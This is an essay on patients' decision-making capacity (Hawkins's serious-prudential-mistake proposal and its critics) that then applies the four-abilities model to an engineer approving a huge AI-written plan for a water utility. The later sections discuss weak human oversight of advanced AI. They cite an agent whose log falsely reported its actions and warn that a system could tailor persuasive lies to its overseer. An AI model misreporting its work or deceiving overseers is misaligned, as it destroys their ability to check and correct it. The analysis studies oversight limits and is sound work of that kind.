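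*Capacity reconceptualized from assessment tool to clinical intervention* proposes treating capacity evaluations as medical interventions with their own risks, and suggests calling them "capacity challenges". Doctors would weigh the drawbacks and benefits before starting one, and avoid those unlikely to change the patient's treatment. This would spare some patients a pointless and possibly humiliating interview. It would not correct the imbalance between patients who refuse treatment and those who accept it, and could make it worse, because testing a patient who agrees with the doctor seldom changes the treatment.

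Assessors' values can also affect the verdict. Swedish psychiatrists interviewed for *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry* considered it important, among other factors, that the patient make a medically sound decision. Some also took a patient's need for involuntary treatment as a sign of incapacity. The experts in the Maudsley study suspected that they had been more lenient with patients who agreed to treatment. Both findings suggest that assessors are sometimes influenced by their opinion of the patient's choice, but neither shows how often that opinion changes a verdict.

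In *The values and rules of capacity assessments*, Hass (2022) argues that neutrality is impossible even in principle. People design a procedure to promote something they value, such as autonomy, so the procedure reflects that value. A rule requiring assessors to ignore the patient's values is itself a decision about how to treat those values, and it can have serious consequences for the patient.

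This shows that a process standard has a moral basis, but not that assessors who follow it must judge what patients value. A secret ballot also promotes certain values and has serious consequences, yet the officials who count the votes don't have to prefer one candidate. The evidence about whom doctors test and how they reach their verdicts is a better reason to doubt that capacity assessments are neutral.

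Hass would replace the supposedly neutral procedure with one that is openly based on values and biased against "serious prudential mistakes". These are choices that damage the chooser's own interests, are virtually irreversible, and leave the chooser much worse off than an alternative they could fairly easily have taken. One example is a patient with lifelong but treatable depression who refuses treatment for an early-stage cancer because the cancer will end the depression. The refusal fits what the patient has believed for years, so an assessor looking for inconsistency would find none.

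### Tracking one's own interests

Hass took the idea of a serious prudential mistake from the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins, who has since given it a more limited role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on capacity, which Hawkins wrote with Charland, distinguishes the concept of capacity from the standards people must meet and the tests of whether they meet them. In her 2023 article, Hawkins proposes changing the concept first.

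In an earlier talk at Oxford, Hawkins compared patients with a manager called Jill, who has to settle a conflict among her staff. We judge Jill's decision by how well it serves the goal of managing well, given what she could reasonably have known. Hawkins thinks medical decisions also have a default goal, the patient's welfare. She therefore defines capacity as the ability to track one's own interests at least as well as most people can.

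The phrase "at least as well as most people can" must refer to a level of ability that most people reach. If it meant deciding better than most people, about half of all adults would fail, and Hawkins rules that out.

Patients sometimes put other things before their welfare, such as saving money or sparing their families a burden. Hawkins accepts that people who are able to look after their interests may also decide to sacrifice them, but she denies that this freedom means much for someone who could not have looked after those interests.

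Under her proposal, patients still need all four abilities. An assessor would find a patient who has them incapable of a particular decision only if both of these conditions held:

- There is good evidence that the patient is making a serious prudential mistake now.
- The patient has a condition known to make people more likely than usual to make prudential mistakes.

Hawkins asks assessors to judge the first condition by considering three things that almost any theory of welfare would include: whether the patient is likely to be happy, meaning that they have a generally positive outlook on life; whether they can engage with the people and projects that matter to them; and how much they will suffer. Assessors would not need a complete theory of welfare to do this. All three considerations depend on how this patient would experience the future, regardless of what the doctor or the family would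 prefer.

The assessors would be specially trained professionals, and several of them would have to justify their judgment to one another. If they could not agree that the patient was making a serious mistake, the patient would keep the right to decide. Hawkins opposes adopting the proposal until researchers have developed the guidelines and training it needs and gathered the evidence for it.

### Terence and Donna

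Hawkins based Terence loosely on Tan and colleagues' interviews with young women who had anorexia. A doctor diagnosed Terence's anorexia two years ago. He was stable for a while, but he is now losing weight again and will probably die unless he lets doctors feed him. He knows that he is ill, extremely thin and in danger, but he would rather die than gain weight. He passes the MacCAT-T, goes without treatment and dies in his apartment several weeks later.

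Donna is an artist in her mid-fifties with diabetes and several close friends. Some years ago she lost a leg above the knee and became depressed, but she responded well to treatment and adjusted fully. She willingly enters hospital to have the other leg amputated. Afterwards she suddenly refuses everything except comfort care, including routine antibiotics. A psychiatric resident learns that her husband has just visited to tell her he is leaving her for someone else. The resident finds that Donna has all four abilities. Donna develops an infection and dies within days.

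Donna is a modified version of Halpern's Ms G, without some details that Hawkins found distracted people from the question of capacity. Hawkins thinks Donna's shock has made her unable to give weight to the future she will probably have. Her refusal still makes sense given what she wants most at that moment, which is to stop feeling abandoned.

Under Hawkins's proposal, both patients would probably lack capacity for these decisions. She calls such verdicts guesses, since nobody has yet collected the evidence. The table also includes two variations she discusses and shows how her conditions apply to Mr Lowe.

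| Patient | Evidence of a serious mistake | Relevant condition | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terence | Strong: his chance of full recovery is still high | Anorexia at an early stage | Incapable |
| Someone with severe, long-lasting anorexia | Unclear: full recovery is unlikely and life may be very hard | Anorexia | Capable |
| Donna | Strong: she has friends, work and a past recovery | Immediate shock after life-changing news | Incapable |
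| Donna with lifelong depression that treatment has not helped | Less clear: she might not recover | Shock and depression | Possibly capable |
| Mr Lowe at 71 | Weak: he knows how dialysis affects his life | None | Capable |

Surprisingly, on Hawkins's view, patients may gain the right to refuse treatment as they become more ill. After 20 years of anorexia, Terence might be no better at thinking about food, yet Hawkins would let him refuse because it would no longer be clear that he was giving up a good life. This makes sense if the aim is to protect people from serious losses, but it is harder to reconcile with her definition of capacity as an ability, since his ability need not have improved.

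### Paternalism and neutrality

Hawkins anticipates the charge of paternalism, which means overriding people's wishes for their own good. She replies that paternalism is objectionable only towards competent adults, so critics cannot settle who is competent by calling her view paternalistic. This is correct, but the same reply could defend a proposal to find all smokers incompetent. Her more substantial reply is that people would still be free to make mistakes, even disastrous ones, because an assessor could override a terrible choice only if the person also had a condition that made such mistakes more likely.

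She admits that her proposal breaks the rule of value neutrality as people usually state it, but argues that it serves the rule's two purposes. It protects patients from other people's ideas of a good life, because assessors must consider how the patient will experience the outcome, and it preserves most people's freedom to choose badly. In her talk, she said the assessor looks for an inconsistency over time between the values a patient would act on now and the rest of the patient's values and welfare. She responds similarly to the worry about judging people by their diagnosis, saying that a diagnosis is never enough under her proposal and that a patient judged to lack capacity for one decision remains free to make others.

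But it can be hard to say which future opinion should count. If doctors treat Terence and he recovers, he will probably be glad, partly because of values that the treatment helped to restore. That seems acceptable for a man who enjoyed life two years ago, but less so for someone who became ill at 12 and whose only adult values are those he has held while ill. Hawkins would have to explain why someone whose values came from the treatment is the right judge of it.

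In 2024 the *American Journal of Bioethics* printed the article with more than a dozen commentaries. In one of them, Emily Largent discusses Dax Cowart, who was burned over 65 percent of his body in an explosion in 1973. He repeatedly asked to be allowed to die, and a psychiatrist judged that he had capacity, but doctors treated him for months anyway. He described his time in hospital as "pure hell". Later in life he attempted suicide, became a lawyer and married several times.

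Hawkins's proposal might have justified treating Cowart in the first few days, when he was in shock as Donna was. Shock is a less plausible explanation for a refusal he repeated for months. The good parts of his later life don't settle whether treating him was justified, because an assessor would also have to count the pain of the treatment. People often adapt to injuries better than they expect, so a rule that relied on the first condition alone could override many ordinary refusals of disabling surgery. Hawkins makes the same point against Pickering and colleagues, arguing that considering the harm of a choice without a further limit would restrict freedom too much.

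Toomey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *The True Self and Decision-Making Capacity*, interpret Hawkins as asking whether a decision reflects who the patient really is. In their research, they gave Americans a story about a person with substantial cognitive decline who expressed a preference for or against treatment. Most participants would have followed the preference, and they were more likely to if they thought the person was still their true self. Toomey and colleagues therefore suggest that authenticity might matter in every case, whatever the patient's cognitive abilities, whereas Hawkins still requires the four abilities.

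Toomey and colleagues acknowledge that public opinion could be wrong, and that a prudential mistake may differ from a betrayal of one's true self. Hass's patient with lifelong depression may be acting entirely in character in refusing cancer treatment and still be making a terrible mistake. If assessors asked only whether a decision betrayed the patient's true self, they would miss many of the mistakes that Hawkins wants them to find.

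Hawkins's second condition also needs a more precise threshold. Suppose 5 percent of ordinary patients would make a serious mistake about some treatment, compared with 8 percent of patients with a certain condition. The condition makes mistakes more likely, as she requires, but if it only adds mistakes and never prevents any, about five of every eight mistakes in the second group would have happened without it. The condition would have to at least double the rate before an assessor could say it probably caused a particular patient's mistake.

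This matters for patients like Appelbaum's 75-year-old woman, who wants to die with her body intact and seems depressed. Assessors might well think that she would adjust to life after an amputation, and depression might slightly raise the rate of serious mistakes. Under Hawkins's wording, that could be enough to override her decision, even though she may have made the kind of choice that other people are free to make.

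## Which ability would fail first in decisions about a far more capable AI system

Disputes about capacity usually concern decisions that most healthy adults could make, and assessors ask whether illness, injury or strong emotion has left a particular patient unable to make them. A decision can also be too difficult for an unimpaired adult. If an AI system becomes far more capable than its supervisors, they may have to approve plans that no human could have written and few could check.

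Nobody seems to have published an answer to this question using the four abilities, so the one argued for here is untested. Two papers come close. Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025), in *Safeguarding Autonomy*, use the model to describe how machine-learning software affects its users' autonomy, but they don't ask which ability would fail first. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose a way to assess whether someone understands enough to decide whether to deploy an advanced AI system. The person would have to reason about the argument that the system is safe, explain it, predict how it would hold up if circumstances changed, challenge it and revise it. Barrett and colleagues designed tests of these skills but had not yet tried them on anyone.

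### An engineer with a plan to approve

In a hypothetical case, an engineer named Ms Varga is responsible for the software that controls the pumps, valves and chlorine dosing at a water utility serving 300,000 people. An AI system that programs far better than she does has produced a plan to rewrite the software with 14,000 changes, each with a page of code and a page of explanation. Her manager wants a decision by Friday. She is experienced, rested and in good health.

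Suppose the utility gives her the whole plan. At two minutes a page, she would need 23 weeks of full-time work to read it, and by the end she would have forgotten most of the beginning. If an assessor tested her understanding by asking her to explain the plan in her own words, she would fail, and so would everyone else at the utility.

She could also fail to understand a shorter plan if its ideas were too advanced for her. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that it could be very hard to explain advanced concepts even to a listener who is only slightly less intelligent. It also points out that programmers could in principle convert any AI system into a huge decision tree made only of "if" statements. People could read each statement without understanding the system.

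Mathematicians are already receiving more AI-generated work than they can quickly absorb. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results (The Indian Express, *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*). The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Mathematicians who advised OpenAI said people still need time to understand the work (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems*, 2026). By the next day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026).

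The release is weak evidence about anyone's capacity. Mathematicians may be able to understand all of these proofs given enough time, and they were not asked to approve anything by a deadline. The release is relevant to Ms Varga because a computer can confirm a proof before people understand it. According to Techno-Science, about 42 percent of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that without such a check or expert review, it is hard to establish that a research-level proof is correct.

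### When a summary replaces the plan

Doctors don't give patients a textbook, and the utility would not really give Ms Varga 28,000 pages. The AI system also produces a one-page summary with six facts:

- The new software would replace the programs that control pumps, valves and chlorine dosing.
- It would fill the reservoirs at night, when electricity is cheap, and cut energy costs by about 15 percent.
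- It would change the pressure more gently, so fewer pipes would burst.
- Staff would have to run the pumps by hand on the night of the changeover.
- A fault could interrupt the water supply or alter the chlorine dose.
- Keeping the old software would avoid these risks but leave its known faults in place.

Ms Varga can restate all six facts and explain what each means. Because assessors measure understanding against what she has been told, she passes easily, although she knows almost nothing about the 14,000 changes.

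Her good score is only meaningful if the summary contains what matters. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh, 2026) presents software to find important facts missing from AI-generated summaries of medical records, and describes such omissions as the summaries' most common failure. Two clinicians checked the software's findings for 25 hospital admissions, and an average of 5.6 omissions per summary were confirmed as clinically meaningful by at least one of them. The study did not test whether a doctor would notice that something was missing. In a capacity interview, an omission would be a failure of disclosure. Ms Varga could score perfectly and still not know the most important fact, just as Jerry Canterbury never heard about the risk of paralysis.

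Some experiments do test whether people notice errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an AI agent that does errands in a web browser and displays its steps with summaries. One errand was to calculate what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with the wrong answer. In a pizza-ordering errand, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

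Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Ms Varga could make the same mistake, because a summary of 14,000 changes can be sensible even if one of them has a serious fault.

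These were small studies of everyday errands, such as buying aquarium tickets, and they don't show that the participants lacked the capacity to make those decisions. They suggest only that a clear explanation can increase people's confidence without making them better at finding mistakes. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews than after reading a human one. The AI gave false answers 60 percent of the time when asked about the products, but people's greater willingness to buy doesn't show that they failed to notice errors.

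### Consequences that nobody has disclosed

Once Ms Varga has a summary she can restate, her next difficulty is reasoning, particularly working out consequences that nobody has told her about. She can work out some of them, for example that if the software fills the reservoirs at night, they will be lowest in the evening, so firefighters will have less water for a large evening fire. The patient with the gangrenous foot also worked out a consequence for herself when she thought of her third-floor flat.

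Other consequences come from how the changes interact. Suppose one change makes each pump wait six seconds before starting, to avoid a surge of pressure. Thousands of pages later, another makes the software treat a pump as broken, and close the valve beside it, if the pump has not started within five seconds. Each change is sensible on its own, but together they would shut down every pump after a power cut. Ms Varga would see the problem at once if someone showed her the two changes side by side, but she is very unlikely to find it herself.

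As plans grow longer, this part of reasoning would probably fail before understanding does, because reading time increases in proportion to the number of changes, while the number of pairs increases roughly with the square of that number (*n* changes form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs). The table assumes two pages per change, two minutes per page, one minute per pair and a 40-hour week.

| Changes in the plan | Time to read them | Pairs of changes | Time to compare every pair |
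|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 minutes | 45 | 45 minutes |
| 200 | 13 hours | 19,900 | 8 weeks |
| 14,000 | 23 weeks | about 98 million | about 785 years |

With 200 changes, Ms Varga could read the whole plan in two days and explain any page of it, but she could not compare every pair by Friday. These figures are illustrative. Good programmers keep the parts of a system separate so that most changes cannot affect one another, and she could skip those pairs if she knew which they were. But some faults appear only when three or more changes combine. The argument applies only to plans that are difficult because they are long. If a short plan relied on mathematics she could not follow, understanding would fail first.

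Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this part of reasoning in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people who knew the programming language Python to complete short tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual situation, but still passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. To find the fault, they had to inspect the code or think of their own test.

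They fixed 28 of these 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. When a failed check pointed to a fault, they readily identified it.

But many of the participants who missed a defect could probably have found it. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed a defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved one, though repairing a defect also takes time. They resolved 28 percent of the hidden defects at first and 51 percent after seeing how their first solutions had performed. This matters because capacity is an ability, as the judges in *Starson* agreed.

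Participants' success also depended heavily on the difficulty of the task. They resolved 75 percent of the hidden defects in one task and 8 percent in another. Each task involved a single function, and the researchers had planted defects that a human could find. Ms Varga's plan is far larger, and its faults may not be of a kind she could recognize.

A capacity interview would not reveal her problem. If an assessor adapted the MacCAT-T to her decision, she would mention consequences, compare the new software with the old, describe the evening fire as an everyday consequence and make a choice that fits her reasons. She would probably receive 8 out of 8 for reasoning even though she had not discovered that the pumps could shut down. The interview tests whether someone can work out some consequences, which is fair for a patient choosing between two treatments, but she needs to find the one that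 matters among millions of possibilities, and the interview does not test that.

A critic could say that Ms Varga failed to understand the plan, because the interaction between the pumps is a fact about it. That would be reasonable if the AI system's developers knew about the interaction and left it out of the summary, though the disclosure would then be mainly at fault. If nobody knew about the interaction, she could have learned of it only by working it out.

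### Believing, imagining and being persuaded

Ms Varga can believe that the plan concerns her despite its complexity. She drinks the water, she accepts that a fault could cut off the supply, and she knows that the utility would hold her responsible. She therefore appreciates the disclosed facts in Grisso and Appelbaum's sense. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues combine understanding and appreciation as being well-informed, but if she receives the whole plan, she could appreciate that all 14,000 changes affect her utility without understanding more than a few hundred of them.

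She would do worse under Buchanan and Brock's definition of appreciation, which requires people to imagine what the outcomes would be like. A patient considering an amputation can talk to someone who has had one, but Ms Varga can't visit a utility that has already used this software, because none has. She can picture a burst pipe and a flooded street because she has dealt with both. It is harder for her to picture the utility in ten years, when the last colleague who could run the pumps by hand has retired and nobody on the staff can repair the software. She also can't imagine what a fault would be like if it hasn't occurred to her that it could happen. Her imagination would therefore fail at about the same point as her reasoning about undisclosed consequences. As with patients, an assessor could hardly hold this against her.

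Her beliefs could still change for bad reasons if she discusses the plan with the system that wrote it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated a political policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The humans trying to persuade them included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and been paid to research them. Compared with a conversation about something else, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

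This advantage probably came from how much the AI systems wrote and how fast they replied. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost immediately. When the researchers limited them to human length and speed, their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. If AI persuades by supplying a lot of information, a long conversation about the plan could make Ms Varga more confident in it while giving her more claims than she could check.

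Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes to policies and donations, and an engineer may be harder to persuade about pumps than a member of the public is about politics. Being persuaded is also not a sign of incapacity, since people can change their minds because of good reasons and the information that persuades them may be true. If the AI system misled Ms Varga, her abilities could still be intact, and the problem would be with the disclosure or with whether she had approved voluntarily.

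### What an approval records

Ms Varga can still express a choice, because she can click "approve" on Friday and again on Monday, whatever she has understood in between. In Alzheimer's disease, the ability to express a choice also tends to outlast the others, and understanding usually declines early. For Ms Varga, however, the order in which the other abilities fail depends on what the utility gives her.

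| Ability | With the whole plan | With the one-page summary |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Fails, because she cannot take in 28,000 pages | Survives |
| Working out undisclosed consequences | Fails | Fails for interactions between changes |
| Imagining the outcome | Fails for unfamiliar faults | Fails for unfamiliar faults |
| Believing that the plan affects her | Survives | Survives |
| Expressing a choice | Survives | Survives |

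A recorded approval is therefore the weakest evidence that she was able to make the decision, because it would look the same whether she had studied the plan for months or never opened it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with records from a software company. It analysed 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed software changes that colleagues can review before adding them to the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. The company reached that goal ten months later, and by then about 90 percent of pull requests were labelled as written by AI. Each reviewer had roughly twice as many to handle.

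Over the period studied, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with at least one human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share that humans approved without comment stayed at around 50 percent. The typical reviewer wrote about as many reviews with comments per month as before but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment.

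He and colleagues did not measure what the reviewers understood. A reviewer may approve a change without comment after reading it carefully for an hour, or may comment only on a spelling mistake. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes than before, so the reviewers may have been right to approve most of them. There was also no reason to doubt the reviewers' capacity, since having too little time is different from being unable to decide. The company's records would have shown the same approvals in both cases.

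Repeated requests for approval may make the record even less informative. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving when an AI agent repeatedly asks them for permission. To supervise the agent well, they would have to assess each step as an expert, keep track of the whole plan and anticipate unintended results, but they can click "approve" without doing any of this.

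### Consenting to an anaesthetic

Patients agree to general anaesthesia without knowing how the drugs make them unconscious, and nobody thinks they lack capacity for that reason. Perhaps Ms Varga doesn't need to know how the software works either. Ignorance of technical details is normal in informed consent, which, as *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) notes, developed in medicine and research because most people could not understand these subjects without an explanation.

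This reply succeeds against the demand for full disclosure. *Canterbury v. Spence* obliges doctors to disclose significant risks, not everything they know about a treatment. Ms Varga's inability to absorb 28,000 pages would then matter no more than a patient's ignorance of pharmacology. But a patient who doesn't know how an anaesthetic works can still learn what it may do to her, because doctors have observed its effects on many people. The comparison holds only if someone could tell Ms Varga the plan's material consequences.

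She could easily learn which districts would lose water if a particular pump failed, how long the staff could run the system by hand, and whether they could restore the old software within an hour. It is much harder to tell her how likely a serious fault is, because no utility has used the software before.

Testing can provide only part of the answer. Suppose the software runs for 1,000 simulated days without a serious fault. If the chance of a serious fault on any day is *p*, and the days are independent, the chance of getting through *n* days without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest *p* that would still give a 5 percent chance of this result is about 3/*n*, or 0.3 percent a day, so the test is compatible with roughly one serious fault a year. To rule out more than one serious fault in ten years with the same confidence, the utility would need about 11,000 fault-free days, or 30 years.

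A computer can simulate 30 years in much less time, but the simulated days have to resemble real ones. If no one thought to include a power cut, the pumps would never shut down in the simulation, and the test would miss the fault that matters most. The engineers who design the simulation need the same ability to foresee undisclosed consequences that Ms Varga lacks.

Mathematical proof has a similar limit. Programmers could try to prove that the software always meets a list of requirements, such as never closing every valve that supplies the hospital. Ms Varga would then have to understand the list instead of the code, which would be a great improvement. But the proof would cover only requirements that someone had thought to write down.

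The software may also change after she approves it. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* argues that informed consent is impossible for some AI products because they can alter how they work, so people cannot know what they are agreeing to. The article calls this "radical ignorance", but adds that people seem able to give informed consent in some other situations where they are just as ignorant of what will happen. The utility could avoid this problem by freezing the software and requiring a new approval for every later change, though Ms Varga would then have more approvals to make.

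Finally, a patient hears about an anaesthetic from a doctor who can draw on other people's research, whereas Ms Varga's summary comes from the system whose plan she is judging. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* warns that an advanced system could produce highly believable lies and tailor them to a particular person's limitations. Even if the system is honest, she needs someone else to check its estimate of the risk. The comparison with anaesthesia would be much closer if independent engineers had tested the software in many utilities and published the results.

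### A standard everyone fails and a standard nobody fails

Whether Ms Varga has the capacity to decide depends on how much ability the decision requires. An absolute standard might require her to be able to foresee the plan's material consequences. She would fail that standard, along with her manager, her colleagues and every engineer they could consult. When a patient lacks capacity, a relative or guardian can usually decide instead because they don't have the impairment that causes the patient's difficulty, but no human substitute could meet the standard that Ms Varga fails.

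A comparative standard would require only the level of ability that most people reach, as Hawkins's definition of capacity does. Hardly anyone could foresee the plan's consequences, so no ordinary adult would fall below that level. Ms Varga would pass, and so would a neighbour who had never seen a pump. A comparative standard works for patients because most adults can make ordinary medical decisions reasonably well. If most adults would be guessing, meeting the standard shows very little about a person's ability to decide.

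The utility could instead compare Ms Varga with other engineers. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners resolved 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Ranking engineers by skill could therefore help the utility choose a reviewer. But the advanced programmers still failed to resolve 43 percent of the defects in short tasks, so being among the best would not show that Ms Varga was good enough for this plan.

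The low standard for patients also protects their freedom to run their own lives, but Ms Varga is deciding for 300,000 people and has no personal right to approve software for them. The utility can therefore assess whether the plan is safe, as well as how she reached her decision, without taking away any freedom that value neutrality protects. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* makes the related argument that, for medical AI, a patient's consent cannot replace rigorous standards.

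Some writers on consent would not accept Ms Varga's approval even if all four of her abilities were intact. According to *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022), valid consent requires the capacity to reason about it, full attention, and true beliefs that include the relevant facts. Ms Varga does not know about the fault in the pumps, so she would fail this test. The four-abilities model is more lenient because it separates a person's abilities from the truth of her beliefs. Others would base authorization on justified trust in the people who checked the plan, which Barrett and colleagues call "warranted deference".

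Because capacity is relative to the decision, the utility could also give her a smaller decision. Suppose she had to approve only 40 changes, for a one-week trial in one district, with the old software ready to take over. On the same assumptions as before, she could read them in under three hours and compare every pair in 13 hours. She might then meet even the absolute standard. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that when software practitioners decide what to let an AI agent do, they already consider the scope of the action, whether they can undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

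Barrett and colleagues would have her list everything she does not grasp and note whether her decision depends on each item. She could leave the mathematics behind the energy savings on the list if the savings themselves are easy to measure. But her decision depends on how the pumps behave after a power cut, so she would have to find that out, explain why she is relying on someone else's answer, or decline to decide.

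Smaller decisions would remove only part of the difficulty. At 40 changes a week, the utility would need almost seven years to introduce the whole plan, and her manager would probably want to go faster. Each new group of changes could also interact with those she had already approved, so by the end she would still face 98 million pairs of changes. But with a trial, she does not have to predict every interaction. If the pumps in one district shut down after a power cut, she can see the fault and restore the old software before the problem reaches the rest of the city.
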